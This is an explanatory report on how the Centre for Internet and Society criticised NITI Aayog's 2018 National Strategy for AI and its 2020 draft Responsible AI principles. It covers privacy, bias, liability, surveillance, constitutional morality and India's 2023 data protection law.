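# The Centre for Internet and Society's responses to NITI Aayog's National Strategy for AI and Responsible AI papers

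## NITI Aayog's AI papers and the organisation that answered them

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper on a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in June 2018. From 2020 to 2022 it issued a series of papers on "Responsible AI", which covered the principles that builders and users of AI systems should follow and how to hold them to those principles. The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation, responded to the strategy in 2018 and to the draft principles in 2020. Its researchers called the strategy a welcome step but objected at length to what they found missing, including an explanation of how a person harmed by an AI system could get a remedy.

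NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India, and "aayog" is Hindi for commission. The Cabinet created NITI Aayog by a resolution of 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. In that resolution, the Cabinet tasked it with providing "strategic and technical advice" to the central and state governments. The Prime Minister chairs it and appoints its chief executive, and the chief ministers of the states sit on its Governing Council. NITI Aayog's *Objectives and Features* describes its mandate as providing "directional and policy inputs". This mandate does not include the power to make binding rules. A NITI Aayog paper is influential because the Prime Minister heads the organisation, but it changes what a company or a police force must do only if a ministry, a regulator or Parliament acts on it.

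Other parts of the government can be much more direct. In March 2024, the government issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It withdrew and replaced the advisory after sharp criticism from industry and others.

The strategy began with the Government of India's budget speech of 1 February 2018, in which the finance minister announced that NITI Aayog would "initiate a national program to direct our efforts" in AI, including research and the development of applications. In response, NITI Aayog ran pilot projects, partnered with technology companies and, on 4 June 2018, published the discussion paper.

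The National Strategy for AI had an uncertain standing from the start. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, called it an "essential pre-read" in his introduction and said it deliberately left out specifics such as execution and cost because these needed wider consultation. Yet the Government of India's *Status of Implementation of Budget Announcements, 2018-19* described it as a "draft discussion paper", added that NITI Aayog was "now working on implementing this strategy", and recorded no sum of money for it. By then, the next promise in the budget speech, a mission on robotics, AI and related technologies under the Department of Science and Technology, had won approval for ₹3,660 crore (36.6 billion rupees) over five years.

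This ambiguity affects how much readers can fairly expect of the paper. NITI Aayog could answer a complaint about missing budgets or timetables by pointing to Kant's introduction. That answer is weaker for complaints about people's rights, because NITI Aayog made detailed proposals on subjects as technical as legal liability.

### What the National Strategy proposed

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* has the slogan "AI for All" and runs to 115 pages. Four NITI Aayog staff wrote the main contributions. They thanked an AI research institute, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the industry association NASSCOM and several companies, including Intel, IBM and McKinsey, and gave the consultancy Accenture a special mention. Their acknowledgements name no organisation that works on civil liberties or consumer rights. Accenture also supplied the headline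 economic estimate, that AI could raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035.

The paper concentrates on five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transport. NITI Aayog chose sectors where it thought private firms would not deliver the social benefits on their own. Banks and manufacturers were already adopting AI because it was profitable, but in health or farming much of the benefit would go to people other than the investor, so the government would have to lead. To show the need, NITI Aayog cited figures such as India's 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, when the World Health Organization recommends one, and its 146,133 road deaths in 2015. The same reasoning about private investment explains why the list omits manufacturing and services, which CIS called an oversight.

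Some of the proposed uses carried obvious risks for individuals. For smart cities, NITI Aayog suggested "sophisticated surveillance systems that could keep checks on people's movement" and software that would gather information from social media to predict disturbances of the peace. It reported that crime in Surat had fallen by 27% after AI safety systems were introduced, but gave no source for the figure and no comparison with other cities.

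The strategy proposes two tiers of research centres. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs), at leading universities and institutes, would do basic research. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), led by industry, would turn the results into products for the five sectors. A new company, whose management team would have a majority of independent private-sector members, would choose which ICTAIs to fund. Despite the stated policy of avoiding funding targets, NITI Aayog suggested ₹50–100 crore for each CORE and ₹200–500 crore of seed money for each ICTAI. It justified spending on research by citing a shortage of researchers. By one count, based on LinkedIn profiles, India had 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates.

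Indian start-ups struggled to get data to train their systems, while large firms could buy it privately. To address this, NITI Aayog proposed a National AI Marketplace with separate sections for data, annotation (labelling data so that a system can learn from it) and finished models. The data section would use blockchain, a shared ledger that records each transaction, so that data could stay with its holders and buyers could not secretly resell it. In NITI Aayog's example, a medical imaging centre would need a patient's consent before selling the scans, and the patient might eventually be paid. Private companies would run such markets, and the government would write the rules on permissions, anonymisation and security. The protection of patients in the example depended on these rules, which did not yet exist.

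The National Strategy for AI describes India's place in the world as an "AI Garage". NITI Aayog reasoned that a product that worked in India, with its size, many languages and shortages, should also work in other developing countries, and summed this up as solving for "40% or more of the world". For example, a system for detecting tuberculosis early could be refined in India and then sold in South-East Asia or Africa. NITI Aayog also called India a "playground" for companies and institutions from around the world, and an "ideal test-bed". It meant this as an economic advantage, but CIS read it from the position of the people on whom companies would try the products.

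Much of CIS's criticism concerns the five pages, out of 115, on ethics, privacy and security. NITI Aayog acknowledged that existing data can contain biases and proposed to look for them one application at a time, measure their effects and then reduce them. For transparency, it favoured explainability over publishing code. Explainability means that people can learn, in terms they understand, why a system produced a given result. NITI Aayog also made seven recommendations on privacy. The first was a data protection law, which a committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna was then drafting; others included sector-specific rules, self-regulation by companies and public awareness campaigns.

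It was more exact about liability, though it offered its scheme only as one possible framework:

- A developer would be liable for damage only if it had been negligent. Under the alternative, strict liability, causing the damage is enough.
- A "safe harbour" would limit the liability of developers who had taken proper steps to design, test and monitor their product.
- Where several parties shared responsibility, each would pay only its own share of the damages.
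- Nobody could sue over a harm that was merely feared or speculative.

All four points would reduce a developer's legal liability, but the section proposes no complaints procedure or regulator for affected people. The plan's main new ethics body, a consortium of ethics councils, would set standards for the research centres, but not for a hospital or city police force that bought its system elsewhere.

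### The Centre for Internet and Society

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) describes itself as a non-profit research organisation working on freedom of expression, privacy, accessibility for people with disabilities, intellectual property and openness, which includes open data and open-source software. It has existed since 2008 and is based in Bengaluru, according to the website of Sunil Abraham, who is named first on its 2018 response to the strategy. That response reflects CIS's long-standing interests, covering disability, patents and open-source code as well as the more usual subjects of bias and privacy.

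CIS publishes its donors' names for each year but not the amounts they gave. For 2018–19 and 2019–20 it lists, among others, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Privacy International, Google India and Facebook India. The MacArthur and Hewlett foundations are listed for 2019–20. Some of CIS's money came from companies with a direct interest in how India regulates AI, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Its arguments do not obviously favour those companies. In 2018 it warned against relying on industry self-regulation and wanted the government to be able to stop firms hoarding user data. The list ends in 2019–20, so it probably does not cover the funding for the August 2020 comments, and it certainly does not cover the funding for the 2025 ones.

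When the strategy came out, CIS was already doing case studies of how organisations in India used AI in health, banking, manufacturing and government. It drew on them for *AI in India: A Policy Agenda*, published in September 2018. The agenda sets out CIS's own proposals rather than replying to any one document, which makes it a useful companion to the responses, which are mostly objections.

CIS found that Indian start-ups often built their prototypes on American and European open data because good Indian data sets were lacking, and then had to retrain the systems on Indian data. It therefore agreed with NITI Aayog about the problem the data marketplace was meant to solve, but its remedy relied more on the government openly releasing data it already held. It wanted any government-initiated marketplace limited to private-sector data, so that the state would not end up selling data it ought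 to publish. CIS also supported the proposed research centres, on condition that lawyers, sociologists, political philosophers and specialists in gender studies worked in them alongside the engineers.

### The earlier Task Force report

Another official body produced an AI plan before NITI Aayog did. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry set up an Artificial Intelligence Task Force on 24 August 2017 and released its report on 21 March 2018. The report covered ten fields, including manufacturing, national security and technology for people with disabilities, and recommended a National Artificial Intelligence Mission with ₹1,200 crore over five years. CIS also responded to this report, on 27 June 2018. Its response, *The AI Task Force Report* (Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah, 2018), welcomed the proposed mission and criticised the treatment of privacy and liability.

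The Task Force had laid down the same ethical considerations for public bodies and private companies. CIS argued that the government should be more accountable than a company for its use of AI, because it is responsible for citizens' rights and holds more power than they do. This argument applies to every later paper in the series. CIS also noted that 11 of the Task Force's 18 members came from AI research or industry, none came from civil society, and only two were women.

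CIS compared NITI Aayog's strategy with the Task Force report and found the strategy better on some points and worse on others. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues credited the strategy with a fuller discussion of ethics but were surprised that it dropped disability, which the Task Force had made one of its ten fields only months before.

They also complained that the government had released both reports inconspicuously and without calling for public comments. However, the Task Force had a website soliciting public input, according to slides by its chair, Kamakoti. People could therefore send in ideas while the members were working, but this did not let them respond to a finished draft. The complaint about the finished report stands, but CIS went too far if it meant that the public could not contribute at all.

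### The sequence of papers and replies

NITI Aayog later asked for comments on drafts, and CIS took part in the first round on the principles. The table lists the government's main papers and CIS's known replies.

| Date | Government paper | CIS's reply |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | AI Task Force report | Hickok and colleagues, 27 June 2018 |
| June 2018 | National Strategy | Abraham and colleagues, June 2018 |
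| July 2020 | Draft principles, for a consultation on 21 July | Comments, August 2020 |
| November 2020 | Draft on enforcement mechanisms | None found |
| February 2021 | Final paper on principles (Part 1) | None known |
| August 2021 | Final paper on putting the principles into practice (Part 2) | None known |
| November 2022 | Draft paper on facial recognition | None found |
| January 2025 | IT ministry's report on AI governance | Comments, 2025 |

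CIS responded directly to two NITI Aayog papers, the National Strategy and the 2020 draft principles. Searches found no CIS submission on the enforcement draft or the facial recognition paper, though one may exist. The draft principles are the only draft that CIS is known to have commented on and that NITI Aayog later finalised, so they offer the best chance of seeing whether CIS's comments made a difference. CIS's known arguments on enforcement date from either before NITI Aayog published its proposals or several years afterwards.

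*Responsible AI for All* (2022), the third paper in NITI Aayog's Responsible AI series, applies the seven principles of 2021 to Digi Yatra, a programme that uses facial recognition to check passengers at Indian airports. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal research organisation, worked on the paper as "Knowledge Partner", whereas in 2018 NITI Aayog had thanked companies. NITI Aayog dated the draft November 2022 and asked for comments by 30 November, which gave outside groups about four weeks at most.

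By 2025 the leading role had passed to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), so CIS sent its last comments there. MeitY had already set up four committees on AI in February 2018, before the strategy appeared, including one on legal and regulatory questions. The report that CIS answered in 2025 came out of an advisory group formed in November 2023 under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) by the business group USISPF. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, headed the subcommittee responsible for the report. In July 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, MeitY appointed another committee to draft a governance framework and told it to draw on existing laws and incorporate public feedback.

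## The 2018 response to the National Strategy: privacy, fairness and the testing of AI on Indians

CIS published its response on 13 June 2018, nine days after the National Strategy came out. Abraham and colleagues wrote it as a follow-up to their comments on Twitter. In a few pages, it makes more than thirty criticisms, many of them only a sentence long. Most are accurate when checked against the text of the strategy, but a few are not, and CIS credited the strategy with a concession on surveillance that NITI Aayog had not made.

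### Privacy and data rights

Abraham and colleagues argued that NITI Aayog took too narrow a view of how AI could harm privacy. They said it recognised the collection and misuse of data, discrimination against individuals, companies' unfair gains from insights about their customers, and the advantage a firm gets by amassing data. They noted that the last of these has little to do with privacy. Their summary omits that NITI Aayog also listed profiling and missing consent, and warned that someone could identify individuals from anonymised data. CIS's criticism of the remedies was stronger. NITI Aayog suggested that companies profiting from insights about consumers go beyond legal compliance and explain how they use the information and what value they give in return, which would inform consumers but give them no new power to refuse.

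CIS named four protections that it thought the strategy had neglected, and added that the strategy did not cover redress. On each point, the table compares the strategy with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 and the 2025 rules that implement it.

| Protection | Meaning | National Strategy | 2023 Act and 2025 Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to explanation | People can learn why an automated system reached a decision about them | Praise for the French version; no proposal for India | No such right |
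| Opting out of automated processing | People can refuse to let a machine alone decide something important about them | Nothing | No such right, though people can withdraw consent to the use of their data |
| Data minimisation | An organisation collects only the data it needs | One of seven endorsed principles, without discussion | Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose |
| Purpose limitation | An organisation uses data only for the purpose it gave when collecting it | Nothing | Consent covers only the stated purpose |
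| Redress | People can complain and obtain a correction or remedy | No complaints procedure | Complaint to the organisation, then to a Data Protection Board; no compensation |

CIS knew that NITI Aayog had endorsed data minimisation, because it criticised the list of seven principles that included it. It fairly objected that NITI Aayog did not discuss the conflict between collecting as little data as possible and training systems that tend to improve with more. But CIS went too far in calling all seven principles generic. Although "deterrent penalties" could belong to almost any law, data minimisation would hardly appear in a law that wasn't about data.

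Purpose limitation matters most for the proposed data marketplace, because selling a patient's scan is a different purpose from diagnosis. NITI Aayog relied on the patient's consent to the sale. In *Niti Aayog's Paper on AI is a good first step*, the technology lawyer Regidi (2018) pointed out that NITI Aayog had paid much more attention to the concerns of data providers, owners and buyers than to those of the people described in the data. She asked, for instance, whether people could still demand access to their data, or its deletion, once it was on the market.

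CIS got one detail wrong when it complained that NITI Aayog proposed sharing government and corporate data without mentioning technologies that protect privacy, such as anonymisation. In the strategy, NITI Aayog called for privacy checks before the release of government data and for the anonymisation of personal data. It also explained differential privacy, a mathematical method for learning about a population while revealing almost nothing about any one person in it.

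### The 2023 Act and what is in force

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The Act meets CIS's demands on minimisation and purpose limitation where an organisation relies on a person's consent, but the government can process data for certain purposes, such as providing subsidies and benefits, without asking for fresh consent. The Act does not meet CIS's demands specific to AI. An organisation likely to use someone's data to make a decision about them must make sure the data are complete and accurate, so a rejected applicant could challenge a wrong income figure, but could not demand to know how the system weighed their income.

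The 2025 Rules add duties for "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government designates because of the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle. These organisations must check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights, and carry out a data protection impact assessment and an audit every year. This is closer to what CIS wanted, but the organisation checks its own software, and the people affected gain no right they can invoke.

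Little of this applies yet. The government set three starting dates, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*: 14 November 2025, 14 November 2026 and 14 May 2027. The first stage brought in the definitions and the provisions establishing the Data Protection Board, according to Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025*. The second covers consent managers, which are registered intermediaries through which people can give and withdraw consent. The third brings in the substantive rights and duties. IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he intended to shorten the transition. Under the notified timetable, however, nobody in India can use these rights in December 2026, eight and a half years after CIS asked for them.

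According to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*, older rules from 2011 remain in force until the Act's final stage. They mainly cover sensitive information held by companies, such as health and financial records, and do not bind the government. Under section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which accompanies these rules, a company that handles sensitive data negligently can owe compensation to the person who suffers a loss. The 2023 Act gives people a regulator to complain to, but its final stage repeals section 43A and replaces it with penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), which go to the government.

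### Fairness

CIS accepted that NITI Aayog had recognised the problem of biased data but found its solutions inadequate. NITI Aayog called its own case-by-case approach "reactive" and gave no Indian example of biased historical data. Abraham and colleagues listed four tools that a regulator could use, none of which appears in the strategy's discussion of fairness: self-certification by companies, certification by an industry body, assessments of a system's discriminatory effects, and investigations by a privacy regulator. CIS did not rank them, although a company's certificate for its own product offers much weaker protection than an outside investigation.

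CIS also attacked the "technocratic" belief that systems correct their own biases as they train on more data. If it meant to attribute this belief to NITI Aayog, it was mistaken, because NITI Aayog itself used the word "technocratic" to criticise developers who assume that algorithms are neutral. NITI Aayog partly shared the assumption, though, suggesting on the same page that algorithms might well be less biased than people because they can take in many more factors.

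The point about data is correct in any case. More data reduces the random error that comes from having too few examples, but it does not remove an error that runs through all the examples. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will record more offences there, and training a system on ten years of such records instead of one will not correct this. CIS also objected on moral grounds that even if a system improves with time, people meanwhile lose services or rights because of its mistakes.

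Even with better data, reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict, a problem NITI Aayog did not mention. The strategy describes a system in Andhra Pradesh that identified about 19,500 pupils in Visakhapatnam district as likely to drop out of school, so that officials could help them. In a hypothetical example, two schools have 100 pupils each. Without extra tutoring, 40 pupils will drop out of the first school and 20 out of the second. There are 60 tutoring places, and the system predicts perfectly who will drop out.

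- If fairness means that every pupil at risk has the same chance of help, the system should give 40 places to the first school and 20 to the second. All the pupils at risk get tutoring, but pupils at the first school are twice as likely to be chosen.
- If fairness means that both schools get the same share, each should receive 30 places. Now 10 pupils at risk in the first school go without, while 10 places in the second go to pupils who would have stayed anyway. A pupil at risk has a 75% chance of help in the first school and a 100% chance in the second.

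The system makes no errors, so more data would not settle the matter and someone has to choose. The choice may also depend on how much officials trust the records. If the second school keeps poor attendance data and underestimates its dropouts, equal shares may do more good.

CIS's own example contrasted Google's AI principles, which it read as weighing costs against benefits, with a human rights approach, under which some harms to a person are wrong even if others gain more. CIS called for computer scientists, statisticians, ethicists and lawyers to study such conflicts together, but did not say which definition Indian regulators should adopt.

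### Explanations, source code and a mistaken citation

NITI Aayog preferred explainability to publishing code because few clients of AI companies would be experts, and because people who knew a system's criteria might game it. CIS replied that explanations alone could not solve every transparency problem. It wanted the government's use of AI to be open to public audit, especially where it affected fundamental rights. It also wanted source code to be available in some circumstances, such as a criminal case in which AI had played a part.

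NITI Aayog's first reason is a weak objection to this proposal, since an auditor or an expert witness can read code that a client cannot. The worry about gaming is more serious, but a confidential audit would deal with much of it. CIS asked for too little, because how a machine-learning system behaves also depends on its training data and the numerical weights it has learned. An auditor with only the source code could miss the cause of a biased result.

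CIS also wanted more discussion of the trade-off between a complex, accurate system and a simpler one whose reasoning people can follow. NITI Aayog touched on this only in a box about an American military research programme that aimed to make systems explainable without reducing their performance. CIS correctly noted that the strategy does not address whether a machine should tell people that it is a machine. The omission is notable because NITI Aayog recommended chatbots for handling citizens' complaints and praised Duplex, Google's system that makes phone calls in a humanlike voice.

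For private systems, Abraham and colleagues asserted that the Indian Copyright Act already contains a right to reverse engineer software, or work out how a program functions by studying it. Their footnote cites "Section 107 of the Indian Copyrights Act", but the Indian Act of 1957 ends at section 79. Section 107 is the fair use provision of the United States Copyright Act, so CIS probably confused the two.

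The section CIS should have cited is Section 52 of India's Copyright Act, under which observing, studying or testing a program to discover its underlying ideas does not infringe copyright. A lawful possessor may also do what is necessary to make another program work with it. These exceptions do not entitle anyone to obtain a copy of the software. A person refused a loan by a bank's system does not possess the bank's software, and so could not use the exceptions to find out why. Section 52 therefore gives the affected person much less than CIS implied.

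### Liability and safety

Suppose that software for reading scans misses a tumour. Under strict liability, the patient would have to show that the software caused the harm. Under the strategy's negligence test, the patient would also have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The developer could then invoke the strategy's safe harbour by showing that it had properly designed, tested, monitored and improved the product.

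CIS replied that standards for testing and quality assurance had to come before any discussion of safe harbours, at least in critical fields such as healthcare and autonomous transport. The argument is strong because, without a standard, nobody can say in advance how many scans a developer should have tested, from which hospitals, or what error rate was acceptable. Courts can judge a doctor's negligence without a complete rulebook because they can compare the doctor with an established profession. A new industry has few settled practices, so whatever its developers already do could become the measure of reasonable care.

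Regidi also criticised NITI Aayog for expecting developers to assess the potential damage from their own products, with no independent assessment even for widely used systems. She worried about the rule that a lawsuit requires actual harm, because a privacy violation may cause no loss that a victim can prove, at least at first.

NITI Aayog proposed finding the component that had failed and preventing a repeat, as investigators do after an air accident. CIS misdescribed this part of the scheme as an attempt to shift the debate about accountability from liability to explainability. CIS could have objected that air accident investigation depends on independent investigators with legal powers, and that the strategy proposed none for AI.

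Its other safety demands were more concrete:

- Every "kinetic" AI system, meaning one that moves or acts physically, should have a kill switch with which a person can stop it.
- A human should be involved in the decisions of any system that poses a significant risk to safety or human rights.
- All autonomous AI should go through a human rights impact assessment.
- Whistleblowers and researchers who report privacy breaches or security flaws should receive legal immunity or incentives.

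NITI Aayog recommended none of these. However, CIS was wrong to say that NITI Aayog saw autonomous AI only as an economic boost. The agency thought driverless cars uneconomic in India because drivers cost so little, and it favoured technology that assists a driver, who can take over at any time. It said this combination was much safer than an unassisted driver and avoided the potential drawbacks of full autonomy. But it had no rule applying the same caution elsewhere. Regidi's example shows why one might be needed. NITI Aayog suggested using cameras to detect tiredness in drivers from their eye movements. If the software mistook narrow eyes for closed ones, an employer could dismiss a competent driver unless someone checked the result.

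CIS also objected to NITI Aayog's reliance on industry self-regulation, arguing that India lacked strong industry bodies and that voluntary rules are hard to enforce. It proposed co-regulation instead, in which industry would draft binding standards consistent with a national privacy law, and a Privacy Commissioner would approve and enforce them. CIS took this model from the Group of Experts on Privacy, which NITI Aayog's predecessor, the Planning Commission, had set up. The objection is exaggerated on privacy, since NITI Aayog's first recommendation was a data protection law and self-regulation came fifth. It is much fairer on liability, where the negligence test depended on developers' self-assessments. CIS also suggested amending existing sectoral regulations, which it expected to be quicker than writing new ones.

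### Surveillance and the AI Garage

Abraham and colleagues argued that the surveillance NITI Aayog proposed for smart cities conflicted with constitutional standards of due process and with the principle that the police need reasonable suspicion. A citywide system monitors everyone, whether or not the police have a reason to suspect them. CIS wanted NITI Aayog to insist that surveillance be lawful and consistent with international human rights norms, which require it to be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

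CIS wrote that NITI Aayog had at least recognised the effect on privacy. But on the page where it proposed the surveillance, NITI Aayog warned that hackers could attack a city's connected devices and did not mention the privacy of the people being watched. Almost fifty pages later, it noted that the Supreme Court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right, but did not apply this to its own proposal. CIS should therefore have criticised it more harshly. The 2023 Act will not fill this gap in privacy protection, because the central government can exempt state agencies from it for reasons such as security and public order.

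CIS objected on the same ground to the AI Garage, NITI Aayog's idea of India as a test-bed. It argued that India had no comprehensive privacy law and no settled rules for AI, and should not seek leadership by "using Indians as test subjects for technologies whose effects are unknown". The AI Garage reappeared in NITI Aayog's draft principles, and in August 2020 Mohandas, Basu and Tandon repeated the objection in *Comments on the Working Document*. They warned that citizens could become "guinea pigs", to the detriment of their fundamental rights, and proposed that India instead lead other emerging economies in writing the norms for AI.

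NITI Aayog wanted a data protection law and did not propose weaker protection for Indians, but it did not require trials to wait for the law. It was already working with Microsoft and the company Forus Health on a pilot to detect diabetic eye disease, and with IBM on crop advice for farmers in ten districts. Such projects could bring real benefits where doctors and agricultural advisers are scarce, so delaying them could also do harm. India could not avoid testing altogether, because systems built on foreign data need retraining for India, as CIS's own research had found, and a retrained system needs testing on the people it will serve.

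The dispute is therefore about the conditions for testing. A farmer who follows bad advice on when to sow may lose a season's income, and a patient whom the software wrongly clears may lose their sight. CIS's argument is strongest if it means that people should know when they are part of a trial, that someone should monitor the results, and that anyone harmed should have a remedy. CIS did not spell out these conditions in either year.

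### Missing sectors, disability and public comment

NITI Aayog did discuss manufacturing, citing a study in which 19% of Indian manufacturing companies already used AI to a significant extent. But CIS was concerned with AI's effects on workers' safety and jobs and, in services, on customers' privacy. Rapid private adoption makes a subsidy less necessary, so NITI Aayog's focus on sectors that private investors neglected was a sensible way to allocate public money. It was a poor way to decide where people needed protection, because rapid adoption also makes safeguards more urgent.

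CIS was also concerned that the National Strategy left out defence, since India was chairing the international expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. The omission is easier to excuse because the Task Force had covered national security.

The omission of disability is harder to defend, because NITI Aayog said it was looking for the uses of AI with the greatest social impact. In 2020, Mohandas and colleagues made a broader complaint that was weaker than the 2018 one. They said NITI Aayog had not considered, in either the strategy or the new draft, how AI could make services more accessible, for example through voice interfaces and support for many languages. This was wrong about the strategy, in which NITI Aayog had suggested chatbots that could speak and write in Indian languages to handle citizens' queries and grievances.

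CIS's complaint that there was no call for public comments was fair, since the strategy gave no deadline or address for responses. Two years later, NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), which set out the draft principles, asked for comments by 20 August and gave an email address. CIS published its comments six days before the deadline.

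## The 2020 comments on the draft principles, and what the final text changed

The draft CIS responded to in August 2020 was a set of slides, and the slide on the seven principles gave only their names. CIS was therefore commenting on those names and the reasoning around them. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIforAll*, the final paper on the principles, gave their wording in February 2021.

### The seven principles

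In the final version, the principles are:

1. Safety and reliability: a system should work as intended throughout its life, with safeguards, and with care and compensation for people it unexpectedly harms.
2. Equality: a system must treat people equally if their circumstances are the same in the ways that matter to the decision.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: a system should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, or deepen old divisions of religion, caste, sex and the like.
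4. Privacy and security: developers should protect the data used to train a system and let only authorised people see it.
5. Transparency: developers should record how a system is designed and how it works, and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible".
6. Accountability: everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their actions, and should assess its risks, arrange audits and provide a way to complain.
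7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony "in any way".

The first principle calls for compensation after any unintended harm, whereas under the 2018 strategy a developer would pay only for negligence. However, NITI Aayog did not say who should pay this compensation.

### Constitutional morality

NITI Aayog derived the principles from the Constitution and the laws made under it. It relied in particular on constitutional morality, a doctrine under which judges measure a law against the Constitution's values, such as equality, even when most people's moral views conflict with those values. For example, if most residents of a city approved of police cameras that single out one religious minority, their approval would not justify the cameras under this doctrine.

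NITI Aayog cited two cases about the law that made gay sex a crime. In *Naz Foundation* (2009), the Delhi High Court held that punishing consenting adults violated their fundamental rights. In *Navtej Singh Johar* (2018), the Supreme Court agreed. NITI Aayog mistakenly attributed both rulings to the Supreme Court. The mistake is awkward because the Supreme Court had overturned *Naz Foundation* in 2013, restoring the offence until 2018.

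In April 2026 the central government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, told nine Supreme Court judges that the doctrine of constitutional morality was not a ground of judicial review, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference*. The case grew out of the court's 2018 decision to admit women of all ages to the Sabarimala temple in Kerala. Critics say the term is indeterminate and gives judges too much discretion. Bhaskar (2026) responds to them in *In Defence of "Constitutional Morality"*. Narrain (2026), in *Constitutional morality and the future of minority rights in India*, expected the ruling to affect everyone subjected to a majority's morality. The judges reserved their decision on 14 May, and one of them has hinted that it will come by 18 December 2026, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*.

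The central government is thus arguing against a doctrine that its own think tank described as the country's prevailing morality. A ruling in the government's favour would weaken NITI Aayog's reasoning more than the principles themselves, because NITI Aayog also based them on articles of the Constitution that would still apply: Article 14 on equality, Articles 15 and 16 on discrimination, and Article 21, from which courts have derived rights to privacy and healthcare. NITI Aayog also listed Article 38, on reducing economic inequality, as a fundamental right, but it is a directive to the government that courts cannot enforce. A worker who lost a job to automation could not sue under it.

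The seventh principle's rule against disturbing harmony "in any way" fits badly with the doctrine of constitutional morality. For example, an audit showing that employers' software rejects applicants from one caste might well disturb relations between communities, but constitutional morality would still favour publishing it. CIS could not have objected to this wording in 2020 because it did not exist yet.

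### Why CIS preferred the Constitution to ethics

Mohandas and colleagues welcomed the draft as the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights. They said earlier ones had paid "lip service" to vaguer notions such as ethical AI. This praise was slightly too generous, since NITI Aayog had mentioned the fundamental right to privacy in 2018. But the draft was the first in which NITI Aayog tried to derive all its principles from the Constitution.

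One of the three, Arindrajit Basu, had already argued for this with another CIS researcher, Pranav MB, soon after the OECD and the G20 adopted AI principles in mid-2019. In *What is the problem with 'Ethical AI'?*, they counted at least 32 sets of ethical principles for AI and argued that most of them turned legal duties into voluntary promises. They compared how the OECD, Google and NITI Aayog handled privacy, equality and due process, and found that most principles used loose phrases such as "seek to avoid" and "encourage". They made an exception for NITI Aayog's call for a data protection law, but noted that NITI Aayog ignored constitutional standards when it discussed bias and explainability.

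The essay borrows four objections from Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher, who compared AI with medicine, where professional ethics works fairly well:

- Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, while AI developers owe their first duty to their employer.
- Medicine has a long record of similar cases that shows what good conduct looks like.
- AI developers lack tested methods for turning principles into practice.
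- Law stands behind medical ethics and can hold doctors to account.

Basu and MB thought the last of these mattered most. They also accused companies of publishing guidelines and funding ethics research to deflect regulation, and disclosed that CIS received money from Google and Facebook for AI research. They still saw a use for ethics on questions the law does not settle. Their example was Project Maven, an American military project to analyse battlefield images with AI. No law barred Google from taking part, but 3,000 of its employees signed a petition against it.

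CIS was right that constitutional law is more specific than a promise to be fair, because courts have spent decades deciding what counts as discrimination. But quoting the Constitution does not make an advisory paper binding, and Indian courts can apply Article 14 to a government department's software whether or not NITI Aayog mentions the article. Private firms are the harder cases, because most fundamental rights bind only the state. NITI Aayog argued in 2021 that anti-discrimination laws already cover decisions made with AI, because those laws do not specify how an organisation must reach its decisions. It added that this holds particularly for organisations with a legal duty to be unbiased, but many private employers and landlords have no such duty.

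Basu and MB had also argued that India needed no separate "Law of Artificial Intelligence", only the proper use of existing law. By August 2020 Basu's position had shifted somewhat, and he and his new co-authors wanted a framework specifically for AI accountability.

### The police officer and the resident

In the draft, NITI Aayog asked whether "users of the AI system" could understand why it had made a particular decision. CIS asked who these users were. Police officers use predictive policing software to estimate where crimes are likely to happen or who may commit them, but the people affected are the residents they stop or watch because of those estimates. In farming, the same person can both use the system and benefit from it, as when a farmer receives alerts directly from it.

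The officer and the resident need different things from an explanation. An officer who learns that the software picked out a street because of last month's burglaries can judge whether to patrol there. The resident first needs to know that software played a part in the stop, then which records it used and how to challenge them. A system could meet all the officer's needs without giving the resident any explanation. CIS added that even a good explanation is not enough when the state uses AI, because the official has power over the person affected.

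CIS overstated its case when it said the draft disregarded everyone but the primary users. NITI Aayog had listed citizens among the groups that AI influences, and had discussed people whom a faulty system wrongly cuts off from state benefits. But the criticism was fair about explanations, because NITI Aayog's example, cancer diagnosis, did not address what patients could find out. In the fuller 2021 version, the problem was that doctors dismissed IBM's Watson for Oncology as wrong whenever it disagreed with them.

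### CIS's other objections to the draft

CIS complained that the draft did not define AI, and proposed the definition from its own sector studies, which describes AI as a "dynamic learning system" used in making decisions and acting on them. Principles that used this definition would not cover software that applies fixed rules, though such software can also stop someone's pension by mistake.

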